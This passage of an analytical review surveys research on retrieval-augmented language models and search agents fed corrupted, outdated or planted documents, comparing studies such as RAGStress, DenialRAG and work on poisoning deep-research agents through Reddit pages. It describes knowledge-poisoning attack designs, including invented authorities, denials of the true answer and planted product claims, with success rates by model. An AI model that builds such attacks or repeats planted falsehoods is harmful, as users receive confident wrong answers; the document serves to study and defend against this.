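When the models had already given an answer, most of them kept it more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed. How often Wikidata's editors had changed a subject's entry made no difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found instead that models were harder to persuade about facts that change or that people dispute, and that this mattered more than popularity. The results probably differ because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts,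 such as who directed a film.

### RAGStress

RAGStress, a study by Amazon researchers, used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. It turned each one into a short reference document that states the question, lists the four options and names the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each document, covering four kinds of corruption at subtle, moderate and obvious levels. With the originals, the collection had 182,546 documents.

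| Kind of corruption | What changes | Right answer still in the passage? | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | A wrong option replaces the right answer | No, except in the list of options | 27–75% |
| Contradiction | An added statement says that a different option is right | Yes, alongside a wrong one | 32–89% |
| Numeric typo | The answer gains, loses or swaps a digit but keeps its letter | Yes, by its letter | 89–96% |
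| Relevance poisoning | Two or three off-topic sentences follow the text | Yes | 94–99% |

The researchers drew 700 questions and put each to five models under 15 conditions: no retrieval, clean documents only, all documents mixed together, and each of the 12 corruptions separately. This gave 52,500 evaluations. The retriever always returned five documents, and the prompt contained no mention of possible errors. Each corruption had only one version of each document, so in those 12 conditions the model normally saw one false document about the question and four about other questions.

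The table gives accuracy, with the factual corruption figures averaged over the three levels.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Factual corruption | Mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |

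With clean documents, all five models scored within 1.4 points of one another, so testing only on those would have made them look like equally good readers. With factually corrupted documents, their scores spread over 47 points. Knowing more did not protect a model, since Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus without retrieval but scored 45 points lower with corrupted documents. It made little difference whether the wrong option was a close rival or clearly inferior, as no model's score varied by more than four points between the levels.

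Llama and Qwen did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They weren't necessarily guessing, however. A model that always believed the document would have scored close to zero.

### Contradictions within one document

In the contradiction condition, the documents still contained the right answer, and a model only had to stick with it. Opus mostly did, but the other models lost 35 to 67 points compared with clean documents.

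| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 23.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 35.7% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 59.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7% | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 88.4% | 90.1% |

For every model except Opus, moderate contradictions did clearly more harm than obvious ones. Subtle contradictions were hedged and obvious ones were bold and unqualified, so the moderate ones, which read as plain, confident corrections, may have been more believable than either. With 700 questions per figure, the gaps of 8 to 15 points are unlikely to be chance. However, Claude 3 Haiku wrote the contradictions on request, and no person checked that the "moderate" ones were moderate, so the extra harm could come from some quirk in how it wrote them.

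The false statement also always came after the true one. Xie and colleagues found that some models favour later evidence, so this order may account for part of the damage. Contradictions between Wikipedia articles have no fixed order, and a retriever may return only one of the two passages.

### The mixed corpus

The mixed corpus held 12 corrupted documents for every clean one, and about 79% of the documents the retriever returned were corrupted. Even so, Opus answered 95.0% of the questions correctly, and Llama answered 74.7% correctly, far above its score without retrieval. Qwen and Sonnet did slightly worse than without retrieval, though Qwen's drop of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

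These scores are less surprising than they seem for a corpus that is 79% corrupted. Of the 12 corrupted versions of a document, six still gave the right answer (those with numeric typos or off-topic sentences), three gave it alongside a wrong one, and only three replaced it. If 21% of the retrieved documents were clean, the reader also received about one clean document per question on average. The mixed corpus therefore tests how models handle flawed documents that mostly contain the right answer, which is much easier than handling a collection that is 79% false.

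### When does retrieval stop helping?

*RAGStress* doesn't give a break-even point, but its averages are enough to calculate one. Suppose that each question gets either wholly clean or wholly corrupted passages, and that a share $c$ of the questions get corrupted ones. Write $A$ for accuracy. With retrieval, average accuracy is

$$(1-c)\,A_{\text{clean}} + c\,A_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Setting this equal to accuracy without retrieval, $A_{\text{none}}$, and solving for $c$ gives

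$$c = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The top line is what clean passages gain, and the bottom line is what corruption costs. With the factual corruption figures:

$$\text{Llama: } \frac{98.6 - 42.3}{98.6 - 27.2} = \frac{56.3}{71.4} \approx 79\%$$

$$\text{Qwen: } \frac{100.0 - 83.1}{100.0 - 29.9} = \frac{16.9}{70.1} \approx 24\%$$

$$\text{Opus: } \frac{99.7 - 78.6}{99.7 - 74.7} = \frac{21.1}{25.0} \approx 84\%$$

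The same sum gives 46% for DeepSeek R1 and 27% for Sonnet 4. Llama and Opus have similar break-even points for opposite reasons. Llama knows so little on its own that it gains from retrieval even when most passages are false, while Opus loses little when they are. Qwen has the lowest point because it knows a lot and gives it up easily. (Llama's 79% has nothing to do with the 79% of corrupted documents in the mixed corpus.)

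Ordinary errors are unlikely to reach even Qwen's 24% threshold. If 3.3% of questions got corrupted passages, the same as the contradiction rate Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia, Qwen would still average about 97.7% on this test. But the average is a poor guide to accuracy on a targeted question. An attacker who fills the top-k for one question raises the corrupted share to 100% for that question, so everyone who asks it is worse off with retrieval, however well the system does on the rest.

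The break-even point is also sensitive to the score without retrieval, and Opus's score looks odd. Opus 4.6 came out in 2026 but scored eight points below Sonnet 4, from 2025. The scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in each reply as the answer, so it could misread a reply that began with an explanation. If Opus's true score without retrieval were 90%, its break-even point would drop from 84% to 39%.

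### From exam questions to Wikipedia

The documents in *RAGStress* were rewritten exam questions, which differ from Wikipedia in ways that probably make the errors more harmful. Each document repeats the question, which makes it very easy to retrieve, then states which answer is supposedly correct and says that the information comes from authoritative sources. A false version therefore resembles AuthChain's invented endorsements more than a mistake in the middle of an encyclopaedia article. An article may also contain other details that expose the error, as in the Washington Monument example, and another article may give the right fact.

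Other features make the results hard to generalise in either direction. One model wrote all the corruptions, and it comes from the same company as two of the five models tested. The models had probably seen MMLU, a well-known test, in training, which would raise their scores when they answered without retrieval. All the questions were multiple choice, so a model could not hedge, mention both answers or say that the sources disagreed.

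The multiple-choice format matters most for the numeric typos. Suppose option C is "100" and the corrupted document gives the correct answer as "C) 10". A model that copies the letter C gets full marks, even if it has also picked up the wrong number. The small drop of 4 to 10 points therefore doesn't show that a wrong year or quantity is harmless. A user who asked for the number might well receive "10". In ClashEval, GPT-4o had to give the value itself, and it repeated the wrong year from the passage.

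### Checking an article with one false detail

If the reader can't be relied on to notice a wrong fact, someone could check the text before it enters the corpus. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, studied how hard this checking would be. They had seven language models write 5,880 misleading articles on 60 news topics, either from scratch or by rewriting a genuine article. GPT-5.2 then scored how each article would look to a fact-checker deciding what to investigate, and an AI agent with web search separately checked the claims.

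Some of the rewritten articles were meant to change only one fact. The table compares a set of these, made with a method based on PoisonedRAG, with articles that the same method produced from scratch. The first three rows show GPT-5.2's scores as percentages of the scale.

| | One fact changed | Written from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| How credible the sources look | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Resemblance to real journalism | 80.4% | 72.9% |
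| Expected effort to check | 38.8% | 52.3% |
| Claims that the agent found support for | 82.7% | 9.5% |

The altered articles kept the real names, institutions and sources of the originals, which made them look more trustworthy, and most of their claims were true. GPT-5.2 rated them as fairly easy to check, requiring something between a look at a few public sources and hours of research. But little in the articles would prompt a reader to check them, and a spot check of two or three claims would probably find no errors.

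GPT-5.2 judged the expected effort only from the text, although its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human annotators. The articles also seem to have contained more than one change. The agent split each article into 10 to 20 claims, so one false claim should have lowered the share of supported claims by 5 to 10 points, but it fell by 13.6. The share of people, institutions and contact details that the agent could confirm fell by about 30 points, which suggests that the models also added invented names. A Wikipedia article with a single wrong date would be harder to spot than these articles.

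Averaged across all the methods, an article cost 1.5 US cents to write and 17.9 cents for the agent to check, about 12 times as much. With the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. At 17.9 cents each, checking the 21 million passages in DPR's corpus once would cost about $3.8 million, though the actual cost should be lower because those passages are 100 words long and the articles were 200 to 400.

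## Can accurate or once-accurate passages mislead?

A statement that was true when an editor wrote it but is no longer true can lead a model to a wrong answer. So can a true statement about a different year, person or place from the one in the question. An encyclopaedia contains many statements of both kinds, and a check for invented facts would not catch them.

### Outdated passages

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which the accepted answer reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, the current correct answer, the formerly correct answer, and dated official sources. In law, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades in which courts deferred to federal agencies.

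The researchers first asked each model the questions without retrieval and kept only those it answered correctly. They then showed it one outdated document and counted how often its answer stopped being right. They call this poisoning, but it is noise by the definitions used here because nobody planted the text to mislead.

With only a neutral label giving its year, the document overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge raised these rates to 75% and 66%. The next table gives the results by field. The prompts for the four open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) included that instruction.

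| Field | GPT-5.5: correct answers overturned | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 74 of 83 (89%) | 66–91% |
| Law | 12 of 46 (26%) | 20–62% |
| Software | 2 of 18 | 17–35% |
| Platform policy | 2 of 15 | 41–54% |

GPT-5.5 had answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without a document, so it was misled even on questions it could answer. The gap between medicine and law is too large to be due to chance, and all four open models also did worst in medicine. The GPT-5.5 samples for software and platform policy are too small to rank those fields. Ahmed and colleagues don't say which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so the 89% may partly reflect an instruction to follow the document.

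Each "document" was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation, and nothing in the model's input contradicted it. A frozen Wikipedia snapshot creates much the same situation. The DPR corpus dates from December 2018, so no passage in it can mention the 2024 ruling on *Chevron*. An article that described the old doctrine accurately, with good citations, now gives a wrong answer to a question about current law. Retrieving more passages wouldn't help, because they all predate the ruling.

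Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, give some idea of how quickly a snapshot ages. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024, used software to find sentences whose facts had changed, and turned the changes into 96,124 questions, or about 19,000 a month. At that rate, about 1.8 million facts would have changed in the eight years since the DPR snapshot. This figure is rough because some facts change repeatedly and some of the edits probably corrected old mistakes.

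Researchers can easily miss this problem when they test on Natural Questions, because its reference answers are about as old as the DPR snapshot and a system that gives the 2018 answer is scored as correct.

### Do dates or warnings help?

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a corpus that contained both old and new versions of articles. They gave the models the current date and the date each document was last changed, and told them to prefer the latest information. Adding an outdated passage to a current one still lowered the scores of the models tested by at least 20%. Because a right answer scored 1, admitting uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, the drop in score is not the share of answers that went wrong. When the system retrieved only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have admitted uncertainty.

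Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals with a clear end date to isolate the effect of dates. They kept the old text the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, setting it either before or after the text went out of date. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the models gave the old answer once it had expired. A model that always switched at the right time would score 100, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

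| Model | Dates only | Text also states when the advice expired | Same information in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Dates alone had little effect, but the two large models switched answers almost perfectly once the text stated when the advice had stopped applying. They only had to choose between two answers, though. An old snapshot usually lacks this information because its editors didn't know when their statements would expire. Someone would have to add it later, when updating the passage might be just as easy.

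A model may also label a document as outdated and still follow it. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded when asked to assess them. In a separate prompt that instructed it to follow the document, it still gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of 53 questions. The model also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, which weakens this evidence. The prompt for answering questions didn't include the model's earlier label, so the test doesn't show whether a written warning would have worked.

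Systems can also use dates to decide which documents to retrieve. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, favouring newer documents lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the current document. A system that has only a single old snapshot has no current document to select.

Models can also respond to the wrong date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) describes an experiment that kept two conflicting revisions and their timestamps fixed and changed only a separate collection-date field. As the title indicates, this change redirected answers.

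### True answers to a neighbouring question

Suppose a user asks how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The right answer is 123, but a page that accurately gives the 2023 figure, 108, matches the search almost perfectly because only the last digit of the year differs. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested pages like this on search agents, models that can run several searches and read pages before answering. An agent using Tongyi DeepResearch answered 108, while one using Gemini 3 Flash kept to the year in the question and answered 123.

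The researchers took 100 questions from each of four difficult question sets. A language model wrote a slightly changed version of each question, with a different answer. For each changed question, the researchers added ten artificial pages with its answer to the pool of search results. These pages competed with the real results for a place in the top ten. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent lost on the original questions, averaged over three runs.

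| Agent's model | xbench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 5.3 | −9.3 | 2.0 |

The average loss was 5.9 points. Only six of the 12 losses were clearly larger than chance, and Gemini 3 Flash did better on BrowseComp+ with the added pages. A neighbouring answer can be a useful clue. For one question about the hero of a video game, the added page named the game, and Gemini used that name to find the hero.

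An encyclopaedia would normally contain far fewer than ten pages repeating one answer. When the ten pages answered several neighbouring questions instead of one, Tongyi's accuracy was 73.0% rather than 49.5%. The layout of the pages may also matter. In a separate test on GAIA, with the claims in ordinary prose, Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer to 19% of the questions, but its overall accuracy stayed at 60%. It got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the added pages, and got the same number of others right that it had previously missed.

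Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked 40 of the neighbouring answers by hand and could verify only 34, so some of the added pages were probably false. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of true pages from that of false ones.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared true but misleading passages with false ones on 959 multiple-choice questions. Some questions ask for a US state's minimum wage on a particular date. For these, the misleading passage gives the wage for another year or state, and the false passage attaches that same figure to the date and state in the question, so both point to the same wrong answer. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions each model could answer without a passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

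| What the model saw | True passage about something else | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| The correct passage, then the misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| The misleading passage, then the correct one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

OLMo 2 raised the average for the six models to 29.3%, while the other five averaged 20.6%. A true passage about something else did little harm if the model also had the right passage, because the two don't contradict each other. Such a passage is mainly a danger when retrieval misses the right one. The agents in *Lazy Grounding* had to find the right page themselves, which may be why true pages still misled them.

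The risk was highest for questions about people or things that share a name, where the true passage alone misled the models 73.6% of the time. These questions came from a dataset of Wikipedia documents. The test passages stated exactly which year, place or person they were about, but real passages often don't, especially after software cuts an article into 100-word blocks.

Models often failed to notice the mismatch. When asked in a separate prompt whether the true passage applied to the question, they correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases. Even on those questions, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when given the passage alone. An instruction to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors, but mostly because the models declined to answer. With the misleading passage alone, their share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

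### Can irrelevant passages help?

A retriever can also return passages that answer neither the question nor a very similar one. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that some of these passages improve answers. They distinguished related passages, such as one about Joséphine's horse when the question is about Napoleon's, from random ones from anywhere in Wikipedia.

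Given only the passage with the answer, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 56.4% of Natural Questions items correctly. Adding one related passage before that passage lowered accuracy to 42.8%, but adding 14 random ones raised it to 58.6%. When asked who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo, the model first answered Han Solo. With added passages about a novelist and the versions of Android, it correctly answered Lando Calrissian.

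The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 35%, is relative. It comes from a test with four retrieved passages, where adding random passages raised accuracy from 18.7% to about 25%. The position of the passage with the answer also mattered. When it was farthest from the question, adding 14 random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 35.3%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, tested how seven kinds of noise affect models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They classed off-topic passages, stray links or code, and strings of random words as helpful. They classed the other four as harmful, namely false statements, related passages without the answer, spelling errors, and questions based on a false premise. For the two models tested most fully, random words raised accuracy by 3.3 and 1.7 points, while false statements lowered it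 by 41.0 and 52.5 points. Spelling errors lowered it by about 2.6 points for both.

In a test of eight models, random words raised average accuracy by 7.5 points, mostly because the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained 2.4 points on average. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model that scores 29.3% when given the right passage is probably having trouble with the test format. The random words may have changed how Llama 2 replied without helping it understand the passage.

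Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found strong evidence of a similar problem in the earlier study. Cuconasu and colleagues had asked for answers of at most five tokens, cut off every reply after 15 tokens, and given the models plain text without the chat format they were trained on. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the benefit of random passages under these conditions. They then used the chat format, allowed replies of up to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the option of replying that no document contained the answer. The table gives accuracy with the right passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

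| Model | Original settings: alone | Original settings: 14 added | Revised settings: alone | Revised settings: 14 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Llama 3 improved so much under the original settings mostly because adding passages made it produce placeholder text less often, rather than because it understood more. With only the right passage, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. Under the revised settings, random passages slightly lowered every model's accuracy. With a differently worded instruction, Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points, so some effect remains, but it gives developers no good reason to add random text.

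Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the test of related passages only under the original settings, so the same restrictions may have exaggerated the harm those passages caused. Llama 2's fall from 56.4% to 42.8%, measured under similar restrictions, does not reliably show how one related passage affects a current model.

Irrelevant text can also do harm. The off-topic sentences in *RAGStress* did little harm, but they followed a document that stated the answer clearly. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten the system had retrieved. Accuracy fell sharply on two of three tasks with most of the retrieval methods tested. It held up on the third, where the model already did well without retrieval.

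## Do newer models and live search agents resist false pages?

On average, newer models resist planted passages better than older ones, but some do worse than their predecessors. Live search agents often adopt a false conclusion after finding one page that supports it.

### One planted passage, eight models

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared eight reader models on the same attacks. The researchers took 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, keeping only those the system answered correctly with a clean corpus. They then added one planted passage per question and gave the reader five retrieved passages. Four of the models were cheaper (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini). The researchers call the other four (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash) frontier models, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of the four is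 among the strongest models of December 2026.

The paper's own attack, also called DenialRAG, names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. For a question about how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has, the correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to an old way of counting. Off-by-one numbers are also common among Wikipedia's ordinary contradictions, but honest mistakes don't come with a reason to ignore the correct number.

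The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three question sets.

| Attack | What the planted text does | Cheaper models | Frontier models | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | Names the right answer and explains it away | 83.5% | 53.2% | 30.3 |
| AuthChain | Cites invented authorities | 73.9% | 49.3% | 24.6 |
| PIA-direct | Pushes the answer directly, much like an instruction | 77.8% | 57.8% | 20.0 |
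| PoisonedRAG, one passage | States the false answer plainly | 54.7% | 42.8% | 11.9 |
| CorruptRAG | Says the right answer is out of date | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 |

All five attacks weakened on the frontier models. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that these models check a passage against what they learned in training. A passage that includes the right answer but labels it wrong gives the model a specific claim to check, and an invented authority may be less persuasive when it contradicts a known fact. CorruptRAG's passage is harder to refute this way because it presents the right answer as outdated. This is consistent with what the model learned, so the model would need newer information to tell whether the answer had changed.

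This is a conjecture, and PoisonedRAG's results complicate it. Its plain false statement contradicts the model's memory just as directly, yet its success rate fell by only 12 points, though it started from a lower rate. CorruptRAG, which claims that an answer is out of date, still held up best, losing 15% of its starting success rate, compared with 22% for PoisonedRAG and 36% for DenialRAG.

The averages hide large differences between models from the same company. The next table shows the paper's average results for each of three OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

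| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | 52% | 69% | 40% |
| AuthChain | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| PIA-direct | 45% | 94% | 55% |
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| CorruptRAG | 46% | 84% | 79% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against all five attacks. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 against all five but worse than GPT-4o against three. CorruptRAG misled GPT-5.5 slightly more often than it misled the cheaper models on average. *RAGStress* also found large differences between models that looked equally good on clean documents, so developers can't assume that a newer model is safer.

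GPT-5.2's 94% may say more about obedience than belief, because PIA-direct comes closest to giving the model an order.

In a further test, adding clean passages did little to protect the two small models. With 19 clean passages beside the planted one, DenialRAG still succeeded on 93% of Natural Questions items with Mistral and 83% with Llama. The denial seems to be the main reason. When the researchers removed it and left only the false answer and its supporting details, success fell by an average of 17 points across four models.

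The scoring may make the frontier models look worse than they are, because a reply counts as a success for the attacker if it contains the false answer anywhere. "Some sources say 24, but the season had 23 episodes" would count. Stronger models may be more likely to explain a conflict in this way. However, the effect was small when Zou and colleagues checked PoisonedRAG's results by hand.

### When success means harmful instructions

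Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reports an even wider spread in attack success rates between models, from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. The test also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But the attack had a different purpose, and succeeded if the model passed on usable instructions for something like bypassing a company's login checks. It used a pair of documents, one mostly harmless and one containing the instructions.

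A model can pass this test by refusing to help with a break-in, without noticing that a document is false, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would repeat a wrong date. Each model also faced only 15 scenarios, and successes ranged from 7 for GPT-5.3 to 14 for Llama 4. With so few scenarios, GPT-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%, and Llama 4's from 70% to 99%.

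Thornton also reports a success rate of 0% on a Wikipedia corpus, although the retriever selected the planted documents for every targeted question. The attack failed only because success also required that the retriever not return these documents for harmless questions, and it did so for more than 90% of them. Security vocabulary is rare in Wikipedia, so any question that touched on security retrieved the planted documents. At least in this sample of 2,000 documents, an attacker who didn't care about being noticed would have succeeded.

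### Agents that write research reports

Deep-research agents plan an investigation, run many searches, read the results and write a long report. They might detect a false page because they can look for confirmation elsewhere.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks. They ran each agent with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each task, they invented a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and had a language model write documents supporting it. One false conclusion credited a chemistry program with a feature that doesn't exist. They then mixed the documents into the agents' search results, without putting anything on the live web.

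| False documents available | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports adopting the false conclusion | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

This measure is stricter than those in most poisoning studies because a report counted only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The model that judged the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The 0% is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent feature by itself.

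The first document caused nearly all the damage. With PoisonedRAG, by contrast, success roughly doubled as planted passages filled all five places. The type of falsehood may explain the difference. Genuine pages often state the right answer to a trivia question, but few would deny the existence of a feature nobody has heard of. The agents may therefore have found nothing to contradict the first document, in which case more documents would add little.

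As with a single-passage attack on a fixed corpus, the attack's overall success rate is the retrieval rate times the success rate once a false document is retrieved. With up to three false documents, WebThinker running Intern-S1-Pro retrieved at least one in 72% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. Running Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved at least one in 98% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 51.0% of those, for an overall rate of 50%. The overall rates are similar because the Qwen set-up retrieved false documents more often but was better at resisting them.

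Timing mattered more than anything else Zhu and colleagues varied. When the false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion. When they appeared only after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5% did. Searching further after seeing a false claim seems to give an agent a chance to displace it. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference.

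Format and attributed institution also affected the success rate. The same false conclusion succeeded 61.0% of the time as a research paper, 53.0% as a blog post, 44.0% as a news article and 37.5% as a social media post. Attributing the paper to a low-authority institution instead of a prestigious one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The researchers didn't test an encyclopaedia article.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access check every document, and they kept only the ones that all five rejected as false. The agents later ran on three of these models. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reject a document when asked to check it and still rely on it when asked to do something else. Because the documents were selected this way, the experiment doesn't measure how often models detect false documents in general.

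Zhu and colleagues also tested one commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its normal search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three. The source affected its results far more than those of the open-source agents, and it adopted only 8% of the conclusions attributed to low-authority institutions. A system may reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a web page it finds, so these rates may not apply to false pages on the web.

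### Pages that agents keep finding

Zhu and colleagues placed their documents where the agents would look. On the real web, an attacker can't predict an agent's queries, because the agent writes them itself and they change between runs. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that this offers less protection than it seems to, because different queries on a topic often return the same pages.

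The researchers tested three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini, on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing a restaurant and investing in cryptocurrency. Pages that the public can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. Some of these pages came up repeatedly, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products.

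The researchers then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a nonexistent product or business to the short extract from one such page. They changed nothing on the live web.

| Agent | Received the altered extract | Named the invented product | Named it, if it received the extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

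The 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. The middle column better reflects an attacker's chances, because an attacker can't force the search engine to return the page. In a harder version, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. With three altered pages, 18% to 31% of all reports named the product, though the planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text.

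The attack's success varied with the topic. Once an agent had received the altered extract, it named an invented roadside assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency only 0% to 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model was more likely to discount claims about an unknown cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

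Naming an unknown restaurant is also a smaller mistake than getting a settled fact wrong. No well-known right answer contradicts the planted one, so little in the model's parametric knowledge would lead it to reject the planted answer. GPT-4o mini is also a cheap model by 2026 standards. The experiment didn't test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderation.

The study provides much more evidence about Reddit than about Wikipedia, which it groups with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora in an "other" category. Those five sites together supplied 6% to 9% of the user-written pages, or less than 2% of everything retrieved. But the researchers chose topics where people look for advice from other people. Wikipedia was the most cited site in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, which covered other topics, so agents probably depend on it more for factual questions.

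The researchers did not test the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web and waiting for search engines to pick it up, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted the products' citations for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). Gemini therefore looks more exposed, but a system can read a page without citing it, and the counts don't measure how either product would treat a false claim.

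### Attacks that learn from failure

In all these experiments the attacker writes a false text only once. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker learn from earlier attempts. Over three rounds, a language model compared attempts that had worked with those that had failed and revised its general strategies for writing false documents. Meanwhile, the search agents received written warnings about strategies the attacker had used.

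The researchers tested five models from Chinese companies (Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1) in a closed copy of the web. They gave each model 100 questions from each of three sets whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows average results for the first round, before the agents had any warnings.

| Attack | Agent relied on the false document | Agent gave no answer | Total |
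|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong name or date swapped into a genuine document | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| The attack that learns | 27% | 48% | 75% |

Wang and colleagues' attack clearly did best on the total, which they emphasise, but it planted a false belief only about half as often as AuthChain. Most of its effect came from agents noticing contradictions they couldn't resolve and declining to answer. By the third round, when agents were warned about the attacker's current strategies, they relied on the false document 17% of the time and gave no answer 48% of the time. Getting no answer harms the user, but usually less than a confident false answer does.

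Wang and colleagues also defined success differently. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's reasoning treated the false document as valid evidence, whereas the usual test is whether the final answer contains the attacker's words. The 51% for AuthChain therefore isn't comparable with the rates in *DenialRAG*.

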